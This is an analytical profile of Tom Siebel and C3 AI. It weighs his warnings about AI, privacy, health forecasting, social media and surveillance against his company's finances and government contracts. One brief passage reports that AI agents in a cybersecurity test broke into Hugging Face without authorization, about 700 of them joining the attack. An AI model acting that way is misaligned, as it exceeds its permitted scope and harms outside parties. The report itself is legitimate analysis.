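# Tom Siebel on AI risk, privacy and misuse

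## Tom Siebel, his company and his stake in AI

Thomas M. Siebel is an American software entrepreneur who founded Siebel Systems and later C3 AI, a company in Redwood City, California, that sells artificial intelligence software to industry, the US military and local government. Since 2018 he has warned publicly that AI will end personal privacy, that social media undermine democracy and that governments will gain new means of controlling their citizens. He is also chairman, chief executive and a leading shareholder of C3 AI, so his career, products and financial stake bear on how much weight his warnings deserve.

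### From sales software to AI

Siebel earned degrees in history, business and computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and worked at the database company Oracle from 1984 to 1990. In 1989 he proposed that Oracle sell Oasis, its internal program for managing a sales force, commercially. Larry Ellison, who ran Oracle, saw no market for it. Siebel then headed Gain Technology, a multimedia software company that merged with Sybase in 1992, and in 1993 he founded Siebel Systems.

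Siebel Systems sold customer relationship management software, which keeps a company's records of its customers, sales and service calls in one place. By Siebel's own count, the firm had more than 8,000 employees, 4,500 corporate customers and $2 billion in annual revenue by 2000. Oracle agreed to buy it for $5.8 billion in September 2005 and completed the purchase in January 2006. Such software is a database about people, so Siebel knew the commercial value of personal records long before he began to warn about them.

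Siebel founded C3 in 2009 and became its chief executive in 2011. The "C" stood for carbon and the "3" for "measure, mitigate and monetize", because the first product was meant to help companies manage their carbon footprints. The company then became C3 Energy, C3 IoT in 2016, after the "internet of things" (machines with sensors that report over a network), and finally C3.ai. It changed its name to follow the market, but its work changed less, because carbon accounts, power grids and industrial sensors all require gathering readings from many separate systems before any analysis can begin.

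### What C3 AI sells

A machine-learning model is a program that learns patterns from past data and uses them to predict or classify new cases. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the model's internal numbers, adjusting them until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. These networks can capture intricate patterns, but their individual decisions are hard to explain. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a deep-learning model that learns from text and can then answer questions and write. C3 AI calls its field Enterprise AI, meaning AI software that companies and public bodies use in their own operations, rather than consumer products.

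Predictive maintenance is a typical use. In an invented example, an operator has 1,000 pumps, each with sensors for temperature, pressure and vibration. The operator combines several years of readings with the repair log in a table that has one row per pump per week. The last column records whether the pump failed within the following month. The model learns from these rows which combinations of readings tended to precede a failure, perhaps rising vibration with falling pressure. It then gives every working pump a risk score, and the operator sends a mechanic to any pump that scores above a chosen threshold.

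Suppose 20 pumps will fail in the coming month and 50 pass the threshold, including 15 of those 20. The model has found three-quarters of the failures, and 35 of the 50 visits are unnecessary. If a visit costs $2,000 and an early repair saves $80,000 over a breakdown, the operator spends $100,000 on visits and saves $1.2 million. A lower threshold would catch more failures but lead to more unnecessary visits.

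A false alarm about a pump wastes a mechanic's afternoon. The same method can use records about people to predict an illness or an arrest, and then false alarms affect patients, employees or suspects.

C3 AI's annual report for the year to April 2026, *Form 10-K* (2026), describes five product areas. The other four run on the C3 Agentic AI Platform. Engineers use C3 AI Studio to build and maintain applications, while C3 AI Applications are ready-made programs for particular industries. C3 Generative AI adds language models. The company says C3 Code builds a complete application, including its data connections, models and security controls, from instructions in ordinary language.

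Six months later, the last of these, C3 Code, had become the main product, and C3 AI no longer sold its older platform and applications separately, according to Reuters' *C3.ai withdraws full-year forecast* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *C3.ai CEO Siebel declares C3 Code the company's only product* (2026) reports that Siebel called this the most important change to the business model since he founded the company. Prices start at $1,000 a month for unlimited users and depend on consumption, according to EconoTimes' *C3.ai Withdraws Fiscal 2027 Full-Year Guidance as SueWallSt Investigates Potential Claims* (2026).

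The change matters for misuse as well as for sales, because a customer who buys an application builder instead of a ready-made maintenance application decides what to build.

### The business in numbers

C3 AI went public in December 2020. It sold 15.5 million shares at $42 each, for about $651 million, and listed them in New York under the ticker AI. Microsoft and an affiliate of Koch Industries bought another $150 million of stock at the same price. The shares closed their first day at $92.49, which valued the company at $8.9 billion, and reached a record close of $177.47 two weeks later.

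For a while, C3 AI looked like a company rising with the AI boom. Revenue in the quarter to January 2025 was $98.8 million, up 26% from a year earlier, according to Earnings Whispers' *C3.Ai Inc Cl A Beats* (2025). In fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 April 2025, the company took in $389.1 million and lost $288.7 million.

Revenue then fell 36% to $250.3 million in fiscal 2026, and the net loss grew to $470.4 million, according to C3 AI's release *C3 AI Announces Fiscal Fourth Quarter and Full Fiscal Year 2026 Results* (2026). The quarterly figures show when revenue fell. Two of them, marked "about", are calculated from the annual total and a 7% quarterly rise that C3 AI announced in *C3 AI Announces Fiscal Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2025).

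| Quarter ending | Revenue ($ million) | Chief executive at the end of the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 98.8 | Siebel |
| April 2025 | 108.7 | Siebel |
| July 2025 | about 70 | Siebel |
| October 2025 | 75.1 | Ehikian |
| January 2026 | about 53 | Ehikian |
| April 2026 | 51.6 | Ehikian |
| July 2026 | 52.4 | Siebel |
| October 2026 | 53.2 | Siebel |

Stephen Ehikian replaced Siebel as chief executive of C3 AI on 1 September 2025. Ehikian had been acting administrator of the General Services Administration, which manages purchasing and property for the US government. Siebel gave up the post because an autoimmune disease had damaged his eyesight, but he stayed on as executive chairman. In February 2026 the company lowered its revenue forecast and announced that it would cut about 26% of its workforce (Bloomberg Law, *C3.ai to Cut 26% of Workforce Following CEO Transition*, 2026).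 Siebel returned as chief executive on 8 May 2026, and Ehikian became president (C3 AI, *C3 AI Announces Preliminary Fourth Quarter and Full Fiscal Year 2026 Results*, 2026).

When Siebel returned, he called the sales of recent quarters "entirely unacceptable, to the point of surreal". However, the larger of the two drops came in the quarter to July 2025, when he was already ill but still chief executive. Revenue has stopped falling from one quarter to the next since his return, but it has not recovered. In the quarter to October 2026 it was $53.2 million, about 29% lower than in the same quarter of 2025.

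C3 AI's losses have more than one cause. Subscription revenue fell by about $100 million in fiscal 2026 while the cost of providing subscriptions rose, so gross profit fell from 61% of revenue to 31%. Sales and marketing cost $237.4 million, nearly as much as the company's total revenue, and research and development cost another $229.1 million. More than half of the net loss, $263.7 million, was stock-based pay, which uses no cash. But the cash used by operations also rose, from $41.4 million to $190.2 million. The company has lost $1.85 billion since its founding.

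C3 AI is in no immediate danger of running out of money, as it held $651.1 million in cash and securities at the end of July 2026. Its problem is growth, and on 2 December it withdrew its fiscal 2027 revenue forecast of $210 million to $240 million, saying that the move to C3 Code makes results harder to predict. At the pace of the first two quarters, revenue for the year would be about $211 million, near the bottom of that range.

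After the news, the shares fell from $10.97 at the close on 2 December to $7.19 at the next day's close, as EconoTimes noted. The lower price is 83% below that of the original offering. 24/7 Wall St.'s *C3.ai Drops 17.8% After Hours, Sliding to $7.19* (2026) estimates that the company's market value dropped from about $1.7 billion to roughly $1.1 billion. The cash the company held in July equals more than half of that lower value. Siebel therefore does not speak about AI as one of the commercial winners of the AI boom.

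It is harder to tell how much of C3 AI's business comes from government. In December 2025 the company announced that its federal bookings, the value of the contracts it had signed with US government customers, had grown 89% in a year, and Ehikian called the federal market "a large growth vector for us". That growth rate doesn't show the size of the federal business or its share of revenue. Recent customers include the Department of War, the Marine Corps, the Defense Logistics Agency and the Department of Agriculture, and the company has also sold a data system to police. *Form 10-K* lists federal government shutdowns among the company's business risks. Government is plainly an important customer, and management was counting on it for growth while total revenue was shrinking.

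### Siebel's shares and votes

Siebel owned 25.6 million C3 AI shares, or 15% of the company, on 31 March 2026, according to an ownership filing reproduced by PortfolioSavvy (2026), a website that compiles such disclosures. In the months after the 2020 offering he sold stock worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and critics faulted him for it. His later sales were smaller. His transactions on 13 January 2026 brought in a net $6.6 million, according to PortfolioSavvy's *THOMAS M. SIEBEL* (2026). FinancialReports' *C3.ai, Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026) records that on 10 February he used stock options to buy 511,732 shares at $2.04 each and sold the same number at $11.66, a gain of about $4.9 million.

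Around his return as chief executive, Siebel bought shares on a larger scale than he had sold them. He put about $69 million into the company, buying 6.17 million shares at $11.16 each. At the 3 December 2026 price, those shares were worth about $44 million.

Siebel's share of the votes at C3 AI is larger than his share of the stock. The company has two classes of stock, with one vote for each Class A share and 50 for each Class B share. By the share counts in *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), the 3.5 million Class B shares make up about 2% of the stock and 53% of the votes. In April 2025, Siebel and entities connected with him held 87.8% of Class B and, together with their Class A shares, 52.4% of all votes. If their Class B holding has not changed since, it alone gave them about 46% of the votes in August 2026, and their Class A shares very probably bring the total to more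 than half. Siebel can therefore largely decide what C3 AI sells and to whom.

His fortune depends much less on the company than his position does. If he has sold no shares since June, he owns about 31.7 million, worth about $228 million at $7.19 a share. Forbes put his net worth at $4.6 billion in October 2026, so his C3 AI stake is about 5% of it.

Siebel's stake in AI has to be weighed separately for each of his warnings. People usually give more credit to a warning that goes against the speaker's interests, and a man who sells AI has no obvious reason to frighten his customers. But C3 AI sells neither social media nor consumer apps, so criticizing those businesses does not hurt his own. Warning about state surveillance could, because governments and police forces are among his customers.

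### Where he has spoken

Siebel's public statements on technology and AI date from 2018 to 2026 and address very different audiences. He wrote an essay for the magazine *Aspenia* in June 2018, and in 2019 he published the book *Digital Transformation* and gave an interview to *Leaders* magazine. The journalist Alan Murray interviewed him for *Fortune* in 2020. In December 2026 he addressed investors on C3 AI's earnings call. Some of these sources have ties to him. C3 AI reposts his interviews on its website, which is a convenient archive but also part of the company's publicity. Murray later joined C3 AI's board, where PortfolioSavvy lists him alongside former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

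## Privacy, health prediction and social media

### What Siebel counts as a risk

Siebel's warnings are mostly about what people and institutions will do with AI. In 2017 Elon Musk called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and urged governments to regulate it early. According to TechRadar's *AI systems are a threat but not the way Elon Musk claims*, Siebel dismissed the proposal as a publicity stunt and said two other dangers were more pressing, the loss of privacy and an attack on the power grid, which networked sensors leave more exposed. He thought roughly nine in ten people would die if the grid of the United States or Britain went down, but he gave no source for that figure.

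He has also warned that machines can fail without anyone misusing them. According to C3 AI's account of his 2018 talk at the Commonwealth Club, a public forum in San Francisco, he said that AI systems must never operate unaided. His example was the Soviet early-warning system that falsely reported an American missile launch in 1983. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite alarm, and a duty officer who distrusted it did not report it as real.

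In 2018 Siebel wanted the displacement of workers at the top of the national agenda, but by April 2023 he expected AI to create 100 jobs for every one it eliminated (SiliconANGLE, *C3 AI's Tom Siebel sees power and peril in AI's march*, 2023). He has presented risk to corporate customers as an engineering problem. Gordon and Murray (2024), in *C3.ai CEO Tom Siebel outlines how AI will transform companies*, reported from a C3 AI customer event on his case for retrieval-augmented generation. A program first searches a company's own documents, then gives the relevant passages to a language model, which writes its answer from them. This reduces invented answers but doesn't stop customers from misusing correct ones.

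An AI system may pursue its task by means nobody authorized, which is neither misuse nor a false alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Siebel told Fortune India that he did not expect computers to become more intelligent than people any time soon, so he had little reason to plan for such a case (*For All Its Merits, AI Has a Darker Side*, 2023).

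### The line between machines and people

Siebel distinguishes uses of AI by what the data describe. He said that models of pressure, temperature or torque raise no ethical issues, but that where AI meets sociology, "it gets pretty slippery, pretty fast". MIT Technology Review's *Regulating Success* (2023) lists the session in which he made this distinction, held on 2 May 2023 at the magazine's EmTech Digital conference. Computerworld's *Q&A* published excerpts, and Hi-Network's *Q&A* (2023) reposted the article that November.

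He gave two reasons over the years. The first is that a model trained on past decisions about people also learns the biases behind them. A model trained on an army's promotion records will favor candidates who resemble the officers promoted before, and Siebel says he advised against building such a system. The second is that deep learning is opaque. At a London event around the publication of his 2019 book, transcribed in Chatham House's *Preparing for Digital Transformation*, he said that simpler models can come with an "evidence package" showing why applicants received their credit scores. A neural network may be more accurate, but he considered it unusable for most commercial purposes because nobody can give the applicant a reason.

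Siebel's line allowed predictive maintenance, his example at EmTech, which C3 AI sold to Shell and the US Air Force, but it did not allow everything the company sold. At Chatham House he described C3 AI's work on credit applications at Bank of America and Santander, where the software cut the time needed to gather an applicant's data from about 70 days to seven. He stressed that a person still made the decision and the software only collected the information. But a system that also supplies a credit score does more than collect information. Customers now build their own applications with C3 Code, and these can fall on either side of the line.

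The distinction is a sound guide to bias, because a pump has no race or sex, and no history of unfair treatment that its sensor readings could carry forward. It is a much weaker guide to harm, because machines that measure only physical things can still kill people. The Soviet satellites, for example, measured light. Siebel said in London that a self-driving car would sometimes have to choose who dies, and that any choice would be wrong. In the same discussion he accepted unexplainable deep learning for telling a MiG fighter from a Boeing 737, saying it would be right "ten times out of ten". But a 737 carries passengers, and he mentioned the task in connection with acquiring military targets.

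### Predicting illness

In health care, Siebel sees both the largest benefit from models of people and one of the worst abuses. He told Fortune India that "privacy is over," and his argument about health care shows how he thinks privacy will end.

A government or an insurer pools the prescriptions, scans, blood tests and medical histories of a whole population, and later adds each person's genome. At EmTech, Siebel said that Britain had a project of this kind costing perhaps £400 million, and that the US veterans' health system had one costing a billion dollars. A model trained on these records then forecasts who will be diagnosed with which diseases in the next five years. Doctors could use the forecast to treat people who are developing diabetes before they need emergency care. But it also shows who is likely to become expensive to treat, and Siebel expects insurers to raise those people's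 premiums and public health services to make them wait for care, which he said has the same result as refusing it if the wait never ends.

The argument extends the usual idea of privacy to health forecasts. When a patient agrees to share a blood test, a forecast made from it is new information that the patient never disclosed and may not want to know.

Siebel said in 2019 that such forecasts were already "within the state of the art", and at EmTech he said they would reach "very high levels of precision and recall". Precision is the share of people flagged by the model who do fall ill, and recall is the share of future patients whom the model flags. The 2019 claim was too strong. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko and colleagues (2025) built a model that forecasts more than 1,000 diseases from the records of about 400,000 people in Britain.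 Given one person who would develop a disease and one who would not, it ranked the right person higher about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. That accuracy is useful to researchers but far too low to reliably identify who will get which disease.

An insurer, however, could profit from a weaker forecast than Siebel assumed. In a hypothetical population of one million, 1% of people develop a disease within five years, and a model flags 80% of them along with 5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 8,000 of the 10,000 future patients and 49,500 people who will not get the disease in that time. Only 14% of the flagged people will get it, compared with 0.2% of those not flagged. Insurers set prices by average risk, so this forecast could justify a much higher premium for flagged people even though it can't tell any one of them whether they will get the disease.

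### Premiums and coverage

"The idea that it won't be used to set rates - get over it," Siebel said at EmTech. US law already forbids using health predictions to set rates for most health insurance. Since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has barred insurers that sell to individuals and small employers from refusing applicants or charging them more because of their health. Premiums in those markets can vary only with age, place, family size and tobacco use, so insurers cannot charge people more because they have cancer or are predicted to develop it. TechRadar summarized Siebel as saying that Americans with a pre-existing condition often struggle to find health insurance, which describes the market before 2014 better than the one since. Insurers can still consider an applicant's health for some coverage, such as short-term plans and, in most states, policies that supplement Medicare (the federal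 insurance for older and disabled people) if the buyer applies after the first enrollment window.

A second law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, prohibits health insurers from using genetic tests or family history to set premiums or decide eligibility, and employers with 15 or more workers from using them in hiring or firing. It does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Some states go further, and Florida has restricted all three kinds of insurer since 2020. The federal law also does not treat a forecast as genetic information if the model used only blood tests and prescriptions.

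Siebel's warning about premiums therefore fits life and disability insurance better than health insurance, which he was talking about. Life insurers have the most to gain from knowing who will die within five years, and in most of the country they can ask for that information because federal law doesn't prohibit it.

Siebel's warning about rationing has held up better. Many insurers require doctors to get approval before certain treatments, and they increasingly use software to help decide. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to review requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A clinician must make any decision to refuse, but the clinician works for a company that CMS pays a share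 of the spending it averts. The pilot targets treatments prone to waste and fraud, and some refusals will spare patients useless surgery. It still comes close to Siebel's prediction to Fortune India that "economic decisions will determine whether you or I can undergo surgery".

WISeR checks a request against coverage rules and does not forecast anyone's health. A tool called nH Predict is closer to what Siebel fears, because it estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in 2023, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off payment while patients still needed care. The company says the tool guides care and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. *Refusal of Recovery* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024) found that UnitedHealth's insurance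 arm refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company automated more of its reviews in those years, though the timing alone does not prove that automation caused the rise.

### The health business

Siebel has a commercial interest in the systems he describes. He told the EmTech audience that precision health, meaning care tailored to a person's genes and records, would be the largest commercial application of AI, and in 2023 he listed it among C3 AI's product lines. In *This A.I. CEO says if governments don't regulate technology, we will live*, Moore (2020) had already reported Siebel's deep concern about bias and criminal punishment alongside his excitement about health care. During the pandemic, C3 AI offered $200,000 in prizes for new uses of the COVID data it had assembled.

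Siebel's company, C3 AI, now pools health data for the US government. In June 2022 it and the software firm CITI won a five-year, $90 million agreement to supply the US Department of Health and Human Services, according to Business Wire's *US Department of Health and Human Services Awards CITI and C3 AI* (2022). In December 2025 C3 AI (2025) announced that the department had chosen its platform to join disease data from the National Institutes of Health with Medicare, Medicaid (the public insurance for people on low incomes), claims and state registry records. The project thus combines medical research data with records of who pays for care, much as in the first step of Siebel's argument.

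The stated purpose is research and better data. C3 AI's *Modernizing Public Health with Enterprise AI* describes the research data as "obfuscated" and "privacy-preserving", which suggests that users cannot readily identify individuals. These announcements don't give the platform a role in approving or refusing treatment, but HHS does want AI in that area, and its AI strategy lists faster claim adjudication at CMS as one of its aims. Whether the pooled records stay with researchers depends on HHS's rules, and Siebel himself argued that neither governments nor companies can be relied on to "act beneficially" with such data.

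In early 2026, soon after the announcement, Condoleezza Rice, a C3 AI director, asked him about his hopes for AI and any warning signs in the Hoover Institution's *Tom Siebel Education Reinvention and AI Revolution*. He answered almost entirely with hopes. He said AI would deliver better Medicare and Medicaid benefits "at a fraction of a cost", with dramatically less fraud. Much of that saving would have to come from software that examines claims, and he did not mention that the same software could ration care. These remarks suited his commercial interest, unlike his earlier warnings.

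### Social media and mental health

Siebel's harshest criticism is of social media, a business he is not in. At EmTech, he said it "may be the most destructive invention in the history of mankind" and called it an unethical application of AI. According to Siebel, companies use phones to manipulate two to three billion people and to regulate their release of dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to signal reward. He said people become addicted and their health suffers, especially that of young women. He also doubted that a free and open democracy could work under such conditions. The evidence for some of these claims is much better than for others, so they need to be tested separately.

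Dopamine release is weak evidence of addiction, since food, music and conversation also engage the brain's reward system. There is better evidence of compulsive use in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. The researchers paid some participants to cut back for three weeks, and their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which is consistent with habit formation. Others could set limits on their own future use, and many did. From these choices, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That is a large share, but it also implies that people would freely choose most of the time they spend.

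Siebel called the link between social media and depression, loneliness and suicide "documented". The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) that it did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. Most studies compare heavy and light users at a single point in time, so they cannot establish whether social media makes people unhappy or unhappy people use it more.

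Experiments avoid that problem. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave either Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election and compared them with people who left for only one week. Leaving Facebook improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of a group of 100 up about two places. Leaving Instagram had a smaller average effect, but among women aged 18 to 24 the effect was about 0.11 standard deviations, or about four places.

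Siebel was therefore right about who is most affected, but the average harm is small. Individual cases can still be severe. In 2022 a London coroner found that online material about self-harm had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of Molly Russell, who was 14. Six-week experiments with adults cannot show how often that happens, or how years of use affect a child.

He also said that social media are the primary exchange for the slave trade in the Middle East and Asia. In 2019 BBC News Arabic found people in the Gulf selling domestic workers through Instagram and other apps. It did not compare online sales with those through agents and brokers, so its findings don't show that social media are the primary exchange.

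### Social media and democracy

Siebel's warning refers to "two to three billion" people, roughly the number who used Facebook each month in 2023. That figure measures a platform's reach, not its influence on what people think. Researchers have tested that influence by altering the feed, the list of posts that a platform's model ranks for each user.

Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months around the 2020 election, they gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected in *Science* that Meta had adjusted its ranking during the study to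 reduce misinformation, which made the ranked feed less harmful than usual.

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 users. After ten days, users' feelings toward the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that switching users from a chronological to a ranked feed moved some of their opinions in a conservative direction. Switching off the ranked feed did not move opinions back, apparently because users kept following the accounts they had found through it. This may also help explain the earlier result on Facebook, where users had already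 spent years with a ranked feed.

Ranking can change opinions, though by small amounts in the periods researchers have measured. Small shifts can matter in a close election, especially if one company applies the same change to everybody. But they are much weaker than the control Siebel described to SiliconANGLE, which he said was "at the level of the limbic brain" (the part of the brain involved in emotion).

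Siebel also fears that outsiders will exploit social media platforms. "What we saw with Facebook and Cambridge Analytica was just a dress rehearsal," he said in Forbes' *Don't Make These AI Blunders* (2019). Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users without proper consent. The breach of privacy was serious, but the firm's methods of persuasion were less impressive. Britain's data protection regulator reported in 2020 that they were mostly common ones and that some of the firm's own staff had doubted their accuracy.

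Generative AI has made forgery easier since then, and Siebel predicted in 2023 that nobody would be able to tell fake news from real. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research center in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who did not know whom they worked for. Some of their claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

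In both campaigns, the material that spread most widely had an institution or a supposed journalist behind it, and the automated comments that best fit Siebel's description of mass manipulation had the least effect. However, OpenAI can describe only the operations it detects, and a campaign that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in the company's records.

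## Government surveillance and China: his warnings and his company's contracts

Siebel fears governments at least as much as social media companies, and China is his main example. He says that China already scores its citizens on their conduct and that other countries, including the United States, will follow. He also says the West is at war with China over AI and must not lose. Both claims bear on the business of his company, C3 AI, which sells software to the American armed forces and has built a database for the police in its home county.

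### Social scoring

Social scoring means rating people on their conduct and using the rating to grant or refuse services. In London in 2019, Siebel called China's "social compliance scores" "pretty scary stuff", according to a Chatham House transcript. Four years later he told Fortune India to expect them "all over the world, even in the United States", because he thinks every government wants to control its population.

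China's social credit system is cruder than that. The government published a plan for it in 2014, partly to deal with fraud, unsafe food and unpaid debts. Drinhausen and Brussee, in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, found a fragmented set of databases and lists aimed mainly at companies, which recorded, for example, whether a firm had paid its taxes or broken safety rules. No agency calculates a single score for every citizen. New measures that the Communist Party and the government issued in March 2025 still used records and lists.

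Some of those lists do restrict people's lives. Chinese courts keep a list of people who have ignored orders to pay debts, and by the end of 2018 travel bans on blacklisted people had blocked 17.5 million purchases of air tickets. But debtors go on that list because of a court judgment, not a model's estimate of their character. The United States has a milder version, denying passports to parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support. A few Chinese cities came closer to what Siebel described. Rongcheng, on the east coast, gave each resident 1,000 points, then added points for things like volunteering and deducted them for things like traffic offenses, though it later made participation voluntary.

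Surveillance in Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained vast numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, is much better evidence for his fear. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police there used with a central database. The system combined personal details, movements and reports from officials, and it flagged people for conduct as ordinary as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbors. Officers then investigated them and sent some to camps. To do this, the police needed only joined databases and a list of what counted as suspicious, not a social credit score.

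Joined databases have also spread in the United States. Firstenberg (2026) reports in *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software* that the government has given Palantir, a data company with early CIA funding, the job of centralizing immigration records. No American agency rates citizens on their general conduct, and the European Union has banned most social scoring since February 2025. Siebel's prediction has therefore failed so far if it means that governments would score citizens, but it looks much more accurate if it means that they could look up most of a person's life in one search, the kind of search C3 AI sells software for.

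### "We are at war"

At Chatham House, Siebel said of AI and China that "we are at war, okay? And it's full game on". When the chairman, Robin Niblett, suggested that a cold war might be the better comparison, Siebel replied that Chinese hackers were entering the European and American power grids every day and could switch them off. He said they had also stolen the US government's personnel records on 21 million people.

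American agencies later confirmed much of the first charge. In February 2024 they announced that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the computer networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a crisis. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years, which dates those intrusions to about the time Siebel spoke. His claim that China could turn off the grid went further than the evidence. In January 2019 US intelligence had judged that China could disrupt something like a gas pipeline for days or weeks.

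The theft of personnel records was also real. It became public in 2015 and affected about 21.5 million people who had been through background checks or were related to someone who had. US officials blamed China. But stealing another government's files is espionage, which states practice in peacetime. Niblett said he would be surprised if the United States were not doing exactly the same. Siebel answered "No doubt", then objected that the Chinese attacks were documented and the American ones were speculation. By then, files leaked by Edward Snowden had documented the National Security Agency's break-in at the Chinese company Huawei.

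His other evidence for a war was weaker. He said that China was spending $20 billion a year on AI for war and would raise that to $60 billion. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, estimated that the Chinese military spent between $300 million and $2.7 billion on AI research in 2018. Siebel also quoted Vladimir Putin as saying in Sochi in 2017 that whoever wins the war on AI dominates the world. Putin was speaking to schoolchildren in Yaroslavl, and he said "leader" and did not mention a war. He added that Russia would share its knowledge if it came first.

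Siebel's call to win this race is hard to reconcile with his warning about surveillance. He told the London audience that China would adopt AI faster because it is run from the top down, and that this would do great harm to people. A Western government that feels it must keep pace has a reason to gather more data and worry less about consent. Siebel trusted that free economies would win in the long run through invention, but he did not say which Chinese practices they should refuse to copy in the meantime.

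The race also helps C3 AI's sales. In Runtime's *C3 AI's Tom Siebel, on a troubling AI request from DC*, the interviewer observed that more than half of the company's customers seemed to be in government or close to defense, and asked why. Siebel answered that defense and intelligence agencies were worried about China, and that "an AI war is something that we do not want to lose". He may well believe it, and Volt Typhoon is independent evidence of the threat to infrastructure. But his claims about spending and about what China could do to the grid can be checked, and on both he erred in the direction that helps sell software.

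### What the armed forces buy

Most of C3 AI's known military work concerns machines and supplies. Its largest published contract is for a US Air Force system called PANDA, which forecasts when aircraft parts will fail. In May 2025 the Air Force raised the contract's ceiling from $100 million to $450 million, for work running until October 2029. A separate agreement, announced in December 2021, lets any part of the Department of Defense buy C3 AI's software, up to a total of $500 million over five years, so it is due to end about now. The government may spend less than these limits, so they don't show how much C3 AI has earned.

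Siebel told Runtime that one of these systems could put 25% more aircraft in the air on any given day. The Air Force has not seen a gain of that size across its fleet. The share of its aircraft fit to fly a mission fell to about 62% in fiscal 2024, though old airframes and missing spare parts could hide a smaller improvement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2022 that the military services were not consistently measuring the results of predictive maintenance.

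Siebel also mentioned command-and-control dashboards at EmTech, according to Hi-Network, and named Special Operations Command, Transportation Command and the National Guard as users of the company's work. Fortune India listed the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates people who need security clearances, as a customer, but did not describe the company's work for it.

In 2019 Siebel also described a project for the US Space Command that involved "identifying objects in outer space or doing target acquisition", and gave the example of telling a MiG from a Boeing 737. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defense crew mistook a Ukrainian 737 for a hostile target and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. A reliable classifier might have prevented this mistake, but a crew could repeat it by trusting an unreliable one.

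By 2023, Siebel counted military "kill chains" that decide without human intervention among the dark sides of AI. The two positions are compatible if a person always makes the decision to fire. But when Runtime asked whether C3 AI prohibits the use of its technology for facial recognition or weapons targeting, he did not say that it did and instead talked about requests the company had turned down.

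### The countries C3 AI refuses

Siebel said in London that C3 AI had "elected not to do business in China". Kell (2023), in *AI and ethics*, reported more broadly that the company will not deal with countries, such as China and Russia, that are not allies of democratic states. Siebel's reason was that "they will misuse these technologies in ways that we can't possibly imagine".

That rule depends on a country's alliances, not on how it treats its own citizens. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy but also a close partner of the United States, so C3 AI can sell there without breaking the rule. Asked about firms like his, Siebel listed companies that were adopting AI, including Saudi Aramco, the kingdom's state oil company. He also named Shell and Bank of America, which were C3 AI customers, but he didn't say outright that Aramco was one. The transcript also includes Rosneft, the Russian state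 oil company, "in the UK". This is probably a mishearing, since the retailer Sears Roebuck appears as "Siri Roblox" in the same transcript.

An oil company would most likely use such software on pumps and pipelines, which fall on the safe side of Siebel's line between machines and people. Such sales would help finance an undemocratic government but would not aid its surveillance.

### Two requests he says he refused

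Two stories about Washington are Siebel's best evidence that he acts on his warnings. He told both at EmTech in May 2023 and again in a later interview with Runtime.

In the first, an official wanted C3 AI to build a personnel system that would decide where to post soldiers and whom to promote. Siebel replied that the company could build it but would not, and advised the official not to have anyone build it. He said past decisions carried a cultural bias, so the system's answer would always be "white, male, went to West Point".

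At EmTech he said the request came from the undersecretary of the Army, under an earlier administration. To Runtime he would say only that it came from one of three large services, "just pick one of them", although West Point is the Army's academy. He cited bias both times, but at EmTech he added that the system would have put the company on the front page of *The New York Times* and brought it before Congress, "and I'm not going with you". His objection to bias could still be sincere, but his fear of a scandal suggests that refusing might have been harder if nobody had been likely to find out.

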